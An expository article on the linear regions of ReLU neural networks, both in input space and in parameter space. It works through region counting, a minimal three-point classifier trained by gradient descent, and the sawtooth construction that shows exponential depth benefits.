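# Linear regions of ReLU networks in input space and in parameter space

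## Two ways to divide up a ReLU network: by input and by parameters

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, everything the network computes is also made of simple pieces. We can find these pieces by dividing up either the network's possible inputs or the possible settings of its parameters. The two divisions look quite different, although both come from the same equation.

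The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies ReLU: if the pre-activation is positive, the neuron is on and passes the total along, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Neurons sit in layers. Those in the first hidden layer read the network's input, those in the second read the outputs of the first, and so on up to an output layer, which computes weighted sums with biases but applies no ReLU. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights and biases together, and $\sigma$ for ReLU applied to each entry of a list, the network is the function

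$$f(x;\theta)=W^{(L)}\,\sigma\big(\cdots\sigma(W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})\cdots\big)+b^{(L)},$$

where the matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and the vector $b^{(\ell)}$ its biases. Even a tiny network has many more parameters than inputs. With two inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons, a second hidden layer of one neuron and a single output, there are $6+3+2=11$ of them.

Training means choosing $\theta$. The designer collects inputs $x_1,\dots,x_M$ with desired outputs $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the mean squared error, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_j (f(x_j;\theta)-y_j)^2$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moving the parameters a short way downhill, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-s\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$,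 where $s$ is the step size.

### Fixing the parameters or fixing the data

During training, the data are fixed and the parameters vary, while the reverse is true after training. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2016) illustrates this with the expression $(ax+b-y)^2$, which is a function of the data $(x,y)$ in testing, with $(a,b)$ held constant, and a function of the parameters $(a,b)$ in training, with $(x,y)$ held constant.

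Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, define one partition of input space and one of parameter space. Both definitions use the activation pattern, which records which hidden neurons are on. In a network with $N$ hidden neurons and parameters $\theta$, the pattern of an input $x$ is a list $A(x;\theta)$ of $N$ ones and zeros.

Fix $\theta$ first. Every input now has one pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern $A$ form an input region:

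$$R_A=\{x : A(x;\theta)=A\}.$$

Now fix a dataset $X=(x_1,\dots,x_M)$ and let $\theta$ vary. Each choice of $\theta$ gives every data point a pattern, and the $M$ patterns side by side make a joint pattern $\mathbf{A}$ with $NM$ entries. The parameters that give the data the same joint pattern form a parameter region:

$$S_{\mathbf{A}}=\{\theta : A(x_j;\theta)=\mathbf{A}_j \text{ for every } j\}.$$

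The input regions fill input space without overlapping, and the parameter regions do the same for parameter space. There are $2^N$ conceivable patterns and $2^{NM}$ conceivable joint patterns, but usually most of them are impossible, because no input produces the pattern or no choice of parameters produces the joint pattern.

Within an input region, $f$ is a single linear function of $x$, because every neuron that is on outputs its pre-activation, every neuron that is off outputs zero, and the network reduces to a chain of linear maps. ("Linear" allows a constant term here, as it usually does in this literature, so $2x+1$ counts.) Theorists have mostly used the input partition to study expressive power, the range of functions an architecture can represent. They have used the parameter partition in work on optimisation and on the complexity measures of statistical learning theory.

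### One equation for both sets of boundaries

To leave one region for a neighbouring one, some neuron has to switch on or off, and a neuron $z$ switches where its pre-activation passes through zero:

$$z(x;\theta)=0.$$

This equation contains both $x$ and $\theta$, and we can fix either one. If we fix $\theta$, the solutions are the inputs at which the neuron switches between active and inactive. They form the neuron's input boundary. If we fix a data point $x$, the solutions are the parameters at which the neuron switches for that point, and they form a parameter boundary.

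For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the equation is $w\cdot x+b=0$. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) uses it in two ways. Fixing $(w,b)$ gives a hyperplane in input space, which is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. Fixing $x$ gives the set of all pairs $(w,b)$ whose hyperplane passes through $x$. That set is a hyperplane in the space of weights and biases, and it always contains the origin, since $w=0$, $b=0$ solves the equation for every $x$. A hyperplane in input space need not contain the origin, and this difference changes the number of regions.

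A neuron with a single input shows how the two divisions are related. Let the neuron compute $\max(0,wx+b)$, and let the dataset be the points $x=1$ and $x=2$. These points give the lines $w+b=0$ and $2w+b=0$ in the $(w,b)$ parameter plane. Suppose $w$ stays at 1 while $b$ decreases from 0 to $-3$. In input space, the neuron's boundary is the point $x=-b$, which moves from 0 to 3, reaching the first data point at $b=-1$ and the second at $b=-2$. In parameter space, the point $(w,b)$ moves straight down and crosses the two lines at the same values of $b$. The neuron is active on both data points at first, then only on $x=2$, then on neither.

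The same holds for larger networks. The parameters reach a parameter boundary exactly when an input boundary reaches a data point, because both mean that $z(x_j;\theta)=0$ for some neuron and some $j$. Until that happens, the input boundaries can move a long way while the parameters stay in the same region. In the example, the boundary can be anywhere between 1 and 2 while $\theta$ stays in one sector.

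Deeper neurons complicate the input side. Take two inputs $x_1,x_2$, a first hidden layer that computes $\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$, and a single neuron in the second hidden layer with pre-activation

$$1-\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2).$$

The first layer's boundaries are the two axes. The second-layer neuron's boundary follows the line $x_2=1$ from the left to $(0,1)$, runs diagonally to $(1,0)$, and then goes down the line $x_1=1$. It is straight within each quadrant and bends only on the axes. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove more generally that, for almost every $\theta$, the input boundary of a later neuron is a "bent hyperplane". It coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region made by the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron.

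### Why input regions are convex and linear regions may not be

Every input region is convex, however much the boundaries bend. That is, the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it. The proof goes layer by layer. Each first-layer neuron's on or off state confines $x$ to one side of a hyperplane, and an intersection of such half-spaces is convex. Within that intersection, the first layer's outputs are linear in $x$, so each second-layer pre-activation is too, and fixing its sign intersects the set with another half-space. The set therefore stays convex, and the same step applies to each remaining layer. Hanin and Rolnick note that the argument works for any piecewise linear activation, including the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where the ReLU is flat.

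A linear region, unlike an input region, is defined by the network's function alone, without reference to its neurons. It is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. In the two-input example, let the network's output be the output of the second-layer neuron. The axes make four quadrants, and the bent boundary cuts three of them in two (in the lower left quadrant the pre-activation is constantly 1), giving seven input regions. On the four where the second-layer neuron is on, the output is $1$, $1-x_1$, $1-x_2$ or $1-x_1-x_2$. On the other three the neuron is off, so the output is zero regardless of which first-layer neurons are on. Those three join into one linear region, so the network has only five linear regions.

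The merged region is not convex either. The points $(-3,2)$ and $(2,-3)$ both belong to it, but their midpoint $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ lies in the lower left quadrant, where the output is 1.

Regions merged here because a whole layer had shut off, and a small change of parameters would not undo that. Regions can also merge by coincidence. The one-input network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ has two input regions, separated by a boundary at zero, but only one linear region because it computes $x$ everywhere. Almost any change to its weights would make the slopes on the two sides differ. Hanin and Rolnick show that the number of linear regions never exceeds the number of input regions, and that the two numbers are very similar for generic parameters. This fits the examples, since a layer of one neuron shuts off easily, whereas a wide layer shuts off only if all its neurons are off at once.

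Authors often treat the two notions as one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use, so a reported count means little unless its definition is given. They showed that the resulting counts always fall in the same order, with activation patterns giving the highest. One of their examples is a network that computes $\max(-y,\min(0,-x))$. It has three linear regions in the sense above, and needs at least four pieces if each must be convex. It has six input regions with positive area, and eight if patterns that occur only on a thin set, such as a line, are also counted.

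### Where the two partitions differ

The input partition depends on $\theta$ but not on the data, while the parameter partition depends on the data and the architecture but not on any particular $\theta$. Adding a data point therefore adds boundaries in parameter space without changing the input partition. A gradient descent step moves the boundaries in input space, but in parameter space it only moves $\theta$ within a fixed partition.

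Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) show in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* how sensitive the input partition is to such a step in networks without biases. With one hidden layer, the set of patterns that occur on full-dimensional regions stays the same under every sufficiently small change of the parameters exactly when the first layer's weight vectors are in general position. This means that any $r$ of the vectors are linearly independent, where $r$ is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons. At any depth, almost every choice of parameters has this stability. So a small enough step typically shifts the boundaries without creating or destroying an input region, although the theorem doesn't specify how small the step must be.

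A second difference lies in the kind of function one finds on each piece. With one hidden layer and one output, the network within a region is

$$f(x;\theta)=c+\sum_{i\ \text{on}} a_i\,(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to hidden neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight and $c$ is the output bias. For fixed parameters this is linear in $x$. For fixed $x$ it contains products such as $a_iw_i$, so it is linear in the hidden layer's parameters if the output layer stands still, linear in the output layer's if the hidden layer stands still, and quadratic if both move. Alexandr and Montúfar prove the general statement. In a network with $L$ layers, counting the output layer, each output on each data point is, within a parameter region, a polynomial of degree $L$ in $\theta$ in which no parameter appears to a power higher than one. Functions of this kind are multilinear. The reason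 is easiest to see by following paths through the network. Leaving biases aside, the output is a sum over all paths from input to output that run only through neurons that are on, and each path contributes the input it starts from times one weight from every layer.

The phrase "linear region of parameter space" is therefore exact only when a single layer varies. Rister and Rubin give a simple counterexample for two layers. Each layer multiplies by one weight, with no ReLU, so the output on the input $x=1$ is $f(a,b)=ab$. This output is 0 at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(1,1)$, so $f$ is neither linear nor convex.

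Regions in parameter space can also be non-convex, with curved boundaries. Suppose the only data point is $x=1$, the first hidden neuron has pre-activation $p$, and the neuron after it has pre-activation $q\max(0,p)+r$. Both are on when $p>0$ and $pq+r>0$. With $r=2$, the settings $(p,q)=(1,-1)$ and $(9,0)$ satisfy this, but their midpoint $(5,-\tfrac12)$ does not, because $-\tfrac52+2<0$. So the region is not convex, and the boundary where the second neuron switches, $pq=-2$, is a curve. In input space, by contrast, the boundaries of deep neurons are flat pieces joined at an angle. The curvature in parameter space disappears only in a slice where one layer varies and the rest stay fixed.

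The loss inherits this structure. Rister and Rubin prove that if the loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output, such as squared error, then the parameter space of any one layer divides into convex pieces, and the loss is convex on each. This need not hold for all the parameters jointly. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, study the hinge loss, a classification loss that is zero once a point is on the correct side by a sufficient margin. Since the hinge loss is piecewise linear, they add its switching points to the parameter boundaries, and within each resulting cell the whole loss is a constant plus a sum of multilinear terms. (Squared error lacks this property because it squares the polynomial.) They also show that the boundaries together have volume zero, so a randomly chosen $\theta$ falls inside a cell, where the loss is smooth,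 with probability one. But under the hinge loss, local minima occur only on the boundaries or in cells where the loss is constant. Anyone looking for bad local minima (settings that no small change improves, although a lower loss exists elsewhere) therefore has to examine the boundaries, where the loss may have no gradient.

### Counting the pieces that hyperplanes make

For the first hidden layer all boundaries are true hyperplanes, in both spaces, and exact formulas give the number of regions. In input space a hidden layer of $m$ neurons gives $m$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions, with $n$ the number of inputs. In general position they make

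$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$$

regions, where $\binom{m}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ things out of $m$. For lines in a plane, general position means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point, and the sum is $1+m+\binom m2$. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive this by adding the lines one at a time. Travel along the new line from end to end: each crossing with an old line completes one new region, and the last stretch out to infinity adds one more. The total is one region for the empty plane, plus one per line, plus one per crossing.

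Three lines that form a triangle divide the plane into seven regions: the triangle, one region across each side, and one beyond each corner. This matches the formula, which gives $1+3+3=7$. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but the reverse of the triangle's pattern never occurs, because no point is on the opposite side of all three lines from the triangle. Hanin and Rolnick point out that the sum equals $2^m$ when $m\le n$, and grows only like $m^n/n!$ when $m$ is much larger than $n$. A hundred neurons with two inputs make 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ conceivable patterns.

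In parameter space the hyperplanes all pass through the origin, which is as far from general position in the previous sense as lines in a plane can get without being parallel. The condition now concerns the directions perpendicular to the hyperplanes: any $d$ of them, in $d$-dimensional space, must be linearly independent. Then $n$ hyperplanes through the origin (here $n$ counts hyperplanes, not inputs) make

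$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

regions. Liang and colleagues credit this count to a classical result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It follows from the other formula. Pick one of the hyperplanes and slide a copy of it a little to one side, off the origin. The remaining $n-1$ hyperplanes cut this copy, which has $d-1$ dimensions, in general position, so the copy has $\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$ pieces. Every region on that side fans out from the origin and meets the copy in exactly one piece. The other side is a mirror image, hence the factor of two.

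Three lines through one point divide the plane into six regions, like slices of a pizza, which matches the formula's value of $2(1+2)=6$ for $n=3$ and $d=2$. The argument behind the formula gives the same count. If we slide a copy of one line to either side, the other two lines cut it at two points into three pieces, one for each region on that side. Three lines that form a triangle make seven regions, but here the triangle has shrunk to a point, which leaves six.

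A neuron with two inputs and a bias has $d=3$ parameters, and each data point contributes one hyperplane in its parameter space. A hundred data points, no three of them on a line, divide that space into $2(1+99+4851)=9{,}902$ regions. Each hidden neuron has its own weights and bias, so it can be in any of its 9,902 regions independently of the others. The output layer has no ReLU and adds no boundaries. Ten hidden neurons therefore give $9{,}902^{10}$ parameter regions, about $9\times10^{39}$. With typical parameters, the same ten neurons divide the input plane into 56 regions.

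## A three-point classifier mapped in both spaces

Ten neurons already give far too many parameter regions to draw. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a network so small that both of its partitions fit in a simple sketch. They wanted an example in which they could follow gradient descent exactly, even with step sizes too large for the classical convergence theory. The network has one input, two hidden neurons and three parameters, $w$, $b$ and $g$:

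$$f(x)=\max(0,wx+b)+\max(0,-wx+b)+g.$$

The neurons have opposite weights, $w$ and $-w$, and share the bias $b$. Both output weights stay at 1 throughout training, and $g$ is the output bias. The dataset consists of the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with labels $+$, $-$ and $+$. The network classifies a point correctly if its output there has the same sign as the label.

No linear function can do this for all three points, since a line that is above zero at both ends is also above zero in the middle. The network can do it with $w=2$, $b=0$ and $g=-1$, which make it compute $2|x|-1$. This is 1 at the two end points and $-1$ at the middle one.

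### Six sectors in the parameter plane

The first neuron's parameter boundaries are the lines $b=w$ for the point $-1$, $b=0$ for the point $0$, and $b=-w$ for the point $1$. The second neuron is the mirror image of the first, so it has the same three lines with $-1$ and $1$ exchanged. The output bias $g$ adds no boundary, so a plane with $w$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical axis shows the whole partition.

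In this plane $b=w$ and $b=-w$ are the diagonals. They make four wedges, at the top, right, bottom and left. The line $b=0$ is the horizontal axis, which cuts the right and left wedges in half. The result is six sectors:

| Sector | Condition | First neuron is on at | Second neuron is on at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $b>\lvert w\rvert$ | $-1, 0, 1$ | $-1, 0, 1$ |
| Upper right | $0<b<w$ | $0, 1$ | $-1, 0$ |
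| Lower right | $0<-b<w$ | $1$ | $-1$ |
| Bottom | $b<-\lvert w\rvert$ | nowhere | nowhere |
| Lower left | $0<-b<-w$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| Upper left | $0<b<-w$ | $-1, 0$ | $0, 1$ |

The left half of the plane repeats the right half, because replacing $w$ by $-w$ swaps the two neurons and leaves $f$ unchanged.

There are only six regions because the neurons share their parameters. A neuron with a single input is on at one side of a threshold and off at the other. On three points this allows six of the eight possible patterns, since the neuron can't be on only at $0$ or off only at $0$. Two neurons with separate weights and biases would have $6\times6=36$ parameter regions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) gives the count for $m$ such neurons and $M$ distinct points as $(2M)^m$. On the input line, however, two neurons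 have at most two kinks and so at most three intervals, whether or not they share parameters.

### One training run in both pictures

The first neuron has its kink at $x=-b/w$ and the second at $x=b/w$. Outside the kinks, exactly one neuron is on, and the output is $|w||x|+b+g$. Between them, the output is constant. It equals $2b+g$ if $b$ is positive, because both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, and $g$ if $b$ is negative, because both are off. The graph is a V with a flat bottom, which shrinks to a point when $b=0$ and the kinks coincide.

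Gradient descent traces a path through both pictures. It minimizes the logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ summed over the three points, where the margin $z$ is the output multiplied by the label ($+1$ or $-1$). The margin is positive when the network classifies the point correctly. The path starts in the top sector, at $w=1$, $b=2$, $g=0$, with a step size of $\tfrac12$. At this starting point, the kinks are at $-2$ and $2$, beyond all the data, and the output is 4 on every data point.

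The first step lowers $b$ to 1.05. The kinks move in to $\pm1.05$, and no neuron turns on or off at any data point. The second step lowers $b$ to 0.54 and leaves $w$ at 1. In the parameter plane, the path crosses the diagonal $b=w$ into the upper right sector. On the input line, the first neuron's kink passes the data point $-1$ and the second neuron's kink passes $1$, so each neuron is now off at the data point its kink passed.

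From then on $w$ grows as well. After the third step the network classifies all three points correctly. After the fifth, $w$ is 1.86 and $b$ is $-0.03$, so the path has crossed the horizontal axis into the lower right sector. On the input line, the two kinks have crossed at the middle data point, where both neurons are now off. The sixth step raises $b$ to 0.19, which turns both neurons on again at the middle data point.

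If $b$ had kept falling past $-w$, the first neuron's kink would have passed the data point $1$ and the second's would have passed $-1$. Both neurons would then have been off at every data point.

Two parameter settings can have the same kinks but lie in different sectors. With $w=1$, both $b=\tfrac12$ and $b=-\tfrac12$ put the kinks at $\pm\tfrac12$, so the three input intervals are the same. On the middle interval, both neurons are on for one setting and both are off for the other. The middle data point lies in that interval, so the two settings belong to different parameter regions.

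### The active cone and the loss floor

A perfect classifier needs a negative output at $0$ and positive outputs at $-1$ and $1$. This is impossible in the top and bottom sectors, because all three data points lie on the flat part of the V and get the same output.

We can work out how low the loss can go there. If the common output is $z$, the loss is $2\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$, since two labels are positive and one is negative. Its minimum is at $z=\log2$. In a logistic model this output corresponds to a probability of $\tfrac23$ for the label $+$, the actual share of $+$ labels in the data. The loss is then

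$$2\log\tfrac32+\log3=\log\tfrac{27}{4}\approx1.91.$$

A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of $3\log2\approx2.08$, so this floor is barely better than no training at all.

In the remaining four sectors, the end points get the output $|w|+b+g$ and the middle point gets $2\max(0,b)+g$. The end points' output is larger exactly when $|w|>|b|$, and a suitable $g$ then puts zero between the two outputs. Nguyen and colleagues call the set $|w|>|b|$ the active cone. It contains every perfect classifier, although a setting in the cone can still misclassify points if $g$ is wrong.

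They call the bottom sector, including its edges, the dead region. The gradient with respect to $w$ and $b$ is zero there, so gradient descent changes only $g$ and can never leave. They call the top sector the "linear region", which here means a set of parameters rather than a piece of input space. In this sector $w$ cancels out of the outputs and has zero gradient, but $b$ still has a gradient, so descent can move $b$ down into the active cone, as it did in the run above.

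Some starting points in the top sector don't lead there. If $2b+g$ equals $\log2$, the gradient is zero and the parameters don't change. If $w$ starts at zero, the two neurons are identical and $w$ stays at zero.

### Logistic regression with a feature that switches

Logistic regression is the standard method of fitting a linear function of given features with the logistic loss. Training inside the active cone is logistic regression with one complication. Write $u$ for the margin at each end point and $v$ for the margin at the middle point:

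$$u=|w|+b+g,\qquad v=\begin{cases}-g & \text{if } b\le0,\\ -2b-g & \text{if } b>0.\end{cases}$$

The loss is $2\ell(u)+\ell(v)$. Both margins are linear in $(|w|,b,g)$, so each data point acts as a feature vector of coefficients. This vector is $(1,1,1)$ for both end points. For the middle point, it is $(0,0,-1)$ when $b\le0$ and $(0,-2,-1)$ when $b>0$. The middle point's input stays $0$, but when $b$ becomes positive, both neurons turn on there and each adds $b$ to the output.

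These feature vectors are linearly separable, although the inputs aren't. The parameter vector $(2,0,-1)$ gives all three feature vectors a margin of 1.

Within each half of the cone, the loss is convex in the parameters, even across the boundary $b=0$. This is stronger than Rister and Rubin's piecewise convexity, which applies only within each piece. The loss is not convex over the whole parameter space, however. The settings $(w,b,g)=(2,0,-1)$ and $(-2,0,-1)$ both have a loss of 0.94, while their midpoint $(0,0,-1)$ outputs $-1$ on every data point and has a loss of 2.94.

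The gradient steps have a simple form too. Let $p=1/(1+e^{u})$ and $q=1/(1+e^{v})$. These are the probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong label at an end point and at the middle point. With step size $\eta$, one step in the cone adds

- $2\eta p$ to $|w|$,
- $2\eta p$ to $b$ if $b\le0$, and $2\eta(p-q)$ if $b>0$,
- $\eta(2p-q)$ to $g$.

So $|w|-b$ never decreases, and the path can't leave the cone through the top. It can't leave from a position with $b\le0$ either, because $b$ and $|w|$ both rise there. The path can leave only in a single step that takes $b$ from above zero to $-|w|$ or below, which skips the lower sector and ends in the dead region. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constant step size is safe if it is at most half the initial $|w|$. A step size of at most 1 is also safe if $2g<|w|+b$ at the start.

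Much larger steps sometimes also work. In one example, training starts at $(0.2,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$ with a step size of 64. The first step raises the loss to about 24, and the second lowers it to about 0.0005. The first step happens to land in the lower right sector, inside the cone, and from there the second step can't reach the dead region, however long it is.

### Convergence onto a parameter boundary

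The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters of a successful run grow without limit. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $(|w|,b,g)$ converges in direction to $(2,0,-1)$ for every constant step size $\eta$ that keeps the path in the cone. After $t$ steps the loss is approximately $5/(\eta t)$.

A rough calculation gives the same numbers. Suppose that late in training $b$ stays near zero, and $p$ and $q$ shrink like $\alpha/(\eta t)$ and $\beta/(\eta t)$ for constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Step $t$ then adds $2\alpha/t$ to $|w|$ and $(2\alpha-\beta)/t$ to $g$. The sum of $1/t$ grows like $\log t$, so $|w|\approx2\alpha\log t$ and $g\approx(2\alpha-\beta)\log t$.

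The margin at the end points is therefore about $(4\alpha-\beta)\log t$. Since $p\approx e^{-u}$ when the margin is large, $p$ shrinks like $1/t$ only if $4\alpha-\beta=1$. The same reasoning for the middle point gives $\beta-2\alpha=1$. These equations give $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, so $|w|\approx2\log t$ and $g\approx-\log t$. The loss is about $2p+q=5/(\eta t)$, and the middle point accounts for three fifths of it.

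The hard part of the actual proof is justifying the assumption that $b$ stays near zero, but the step formulas show why it is plausible. With these values of $p$ and $q$, a step adds about $2/t$ to $b$ when $b\le0$ and subtracts about $4/t$ when $b>0$. Because the sum of $1/t$ has no upper limit, repeated steps in either direction eventually push $b$ across zero. So $b$ keeps crossing zero in smaller and smaller steps, with roughly two steps up for each step down.

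On the input line, both kinks, at $\pm b/w$, therefore converge to the middle data point and keep crossing it. In *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022) sort data points into three types according to how the squared loss changes as one kink moves across them. A kink passes through the first type, moves away from the second on either side, and moves towards the third, called an attractor, from either side. The middle point has the same effect here as an attractor, although the loss is logistic and the two kinks move together.

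The limiting direction therefore lies on the boundary $b=0$ between two parameter regions. It is the direction of $(2,0,-1)$, the shortest parameter vector that gives all three points a margin of at least 1. If $b$ is positive, the middle point requires $g\le-1-2b$, and the end points then require $|w|\ge2+b$. If $b$ is negative, the middle point requires $g\le-1$, and the end points then require $|w|\ge2+|b|$. So moving $b$ away from zero in either direction makes the vector longer.

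Up to a growing scale factor, the network approaches $2|x|-1$, which has two input intervals instead of three and changes sign at $\pm\tfrac12$. The sign changes approach these positions very slowly. With $\eta=1$, they are at about $\pm0.475$ after 100,000 steps, according to the formula that Nguyen and colleagues derive for the trained network. If the step size grows in proportion to $|w|$, with a constant of at most $\tfrac14$, the limiting direction stays the same and the loss falls faster, like $1/(t\log t)$.

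### From three parameters to larger networks

Some of this behaviour depends on the tied weights. Nguyen and colleagues also analyse a version in which the neurons have separate weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ but still share $b$. Both neurons therefore have the same activation state at $x=0$, so 18 of the 36 parameter regions remain. The active cone now requires $w_1$ and $w_2$ to have opposite signs and both to exceed $|b|$ in absolute value.

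In this version a path can leave the cone through the top, because $b$ can overtake the weights. Both end points contribute to the gradient of $b$, but only one contributes to the gradient of each separate weight. With tied weights, both end points also contribute to the gradient of the single $w$.

In one example, the tied network starts at $w=1$, $b=0.9$ and $g=-5$, and the untied network starts at the same function, with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$. For any constant step size up to 1, the tied network stays in the cone and its loss tends to zero. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the untied network leaves the cone almost at once and its loss settles at $\log\frac{27}{4}$. Both networks start with the same function and data, so the difference comes entirely from the parametrisation. The convergence proof for the untied network covers only starting points close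 enough to the limiting direction, $(w_1,w_2,b,g)=(2,-2,0,-1)$.

A related example shows that gradient descent can converge to a boundary without the switching. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network of two independent neurons, one added and one subtracted, on the points $-1$ and $1$ with opposite labels. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent with small steps again converges to a direction in which the kinks lie on data points, one at $-1$ and the other at $1$. But each neuron is already off at the point its kink approaches, and the kink never reaches that point. The activation pattern therefore stops changing, even though the limiting direction is on a parameter boundary. The position where the output changes sign converges at a rate of only $1/\log t$, as in the three-point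 network.

Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, bound the number of linear regions in input space for wide networks with one input. They consider data whose labels come from the sign of a network with $r$ neurons. Under their assumptions on the data and the initial weights, gradient flow very probably converges in direction to a network with at most $32r+67$ linear regions, however many neurons it has. Labels in the order $+,-,+$ need $r=2$, so the bound is 131, far above the two linear regions of the three-point limit.

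Nguyen and colleagues also looked for active cones and dead regions in a more ordinary setting, the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained networks with 16 hidden neurons to tell 4s from 7s, using 32 images of each. They fixed the output weights in 15 runs and trained the output layer in another 15, each time using every combination of three initialisations and five step sizes. In this experiment an active cone is any parameter region that contains a perfect classifier.

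Of the 30 runs, 23 fitted the data within 32 steps and stayed in active cones afterwards. The other seven ended with every hidden neuron off on every image. All seven had a trained output layer and a step size of at least 0.02.

The 23 successful runs stayed in active cones, but this is not very informative because a region that contains a perfect classifier is active by definition. It is more informative that every run ended with either all images classified correctly or all neurons off. In the three-point network, any path that enters the active cone has the same two possible outcomes.

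All 30 runs started in active cones, and nine of the successful ones left them temporarily between steps 4 and 14. But in the three-point network with tied weights, a path that leaves the cone never returns.

The 4s and 7s are also linearly separable, unlike the three points, so the region where every neuron is on for every image contains a perfect classifier. The top sector of the three-point plane contains none. These runs could test for a dead region, but not for a loss floor on the other side of the cone.

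## The sawtooth network and its exponentially many input regions

A network with one input and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, like the three-point network, has at most $m+1$ linear pieces, because each neuron adds at most one kink. Deeper networks can have far more. The standard example repeatedly applies one small network to its own output.

The small network computes the tent map,

$$t(x)=2[x]_+-4[x-\tfrac12]_+,\qquad 0\le x\le1,$$

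where $[z]_+$ is short for $\max(0,z)$. It has two neurons. Up to $x=\tfrac12$ only the first is on, and the graph rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. After that both are on, the slope is $2-4=-2$, and the graph falls back to 0 at $x=1$.

Applying $t$ to its own output gives a function with two teeth and four pieces, with slopes of $\pm4$. As $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $t(t(x))$ traces a complete tent with its peak at $x=\tfrac14$. As $x$ goes from $\tfrac12$ to 1, $t(x)$ falls from 1 to 0, so $t(t(x))$ traces the same tent in reverse. Each of the four pieces again covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so a third application turns each one into a tent. After $k$ applications there are $2^{k-1}$ teeth and $2^k$ pieces, with slopes of $\pm2^k$.

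Each application is one hidden layer of two neurons in the network. The weighted sum $2h_1-4h_2$ of one layer's outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ becomes part of the next layer's pre-activations. Ten layers of two neurons therefore give 1,024 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21. Both networks have 61 parameters.

The 1,024 pieces are also input regions. Between 0 and 1, the first neuron of every layer is on except at isolated points, so the activation pattern depends only on the second neuron in each of the ten layers. All $2^{10}$ patterns of these neurons occur, one on each piece. The second neuron in layer $k$ switches wherever the output of the previous layers equals $\tfrac12$, which happens at $2^{k-1}$ points. Its input boundary therefore grows from one point in the first layer to 512 in the tenth.

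### What the sawtooth proves about depth

In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) used this construction to prove that shallow networks can't approximate some deep ones. His version applies one more ReLU to the output of each tent, so each tent takes three neurons. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) count a total of $3n+4$ neurons for $2^n$ teeth in this version.

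Telgarsky's task is to classify $2^k$ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The sawtooth with $k$ tents classifies every point correctly, since it equals 0 on one class and 1 on the other. To show that other networks fail, he counts their linear pieces. The sum of two functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces has at most $p+q$ pieces, because every kink in the sum comes from one of the two functions. Their composition can have $pq$ pieces, because the outputs on each piece of the inner function can span all the pieces of the outer one. Therefore a network with $l$ layers of $m$ neurons has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

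A function with $p$ pieces splits the line into at most $2p$ intervals on which its classification stays the same. If three or more alternating points fall into one interval, at least a third of them get the wrong label. A network with 20 neurons in one hidden layer has $p=21$ and therefore at most 42 intervals, so it misclassifies at least 314 of 1,024 alternating points. In general, Telgarsky proves that a network with $l$ layers of at most $2^{(k-3)/l-1}$ neurons misclassifies at least a sixth of the $2^k$ points.

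A later theorem compares networks over the whole unit cube instead of on a finite set of points. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, constructs for every $k$ a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ neurons. Any ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons differs from it by at least $\tfrac1{64}$ on average over the cube.

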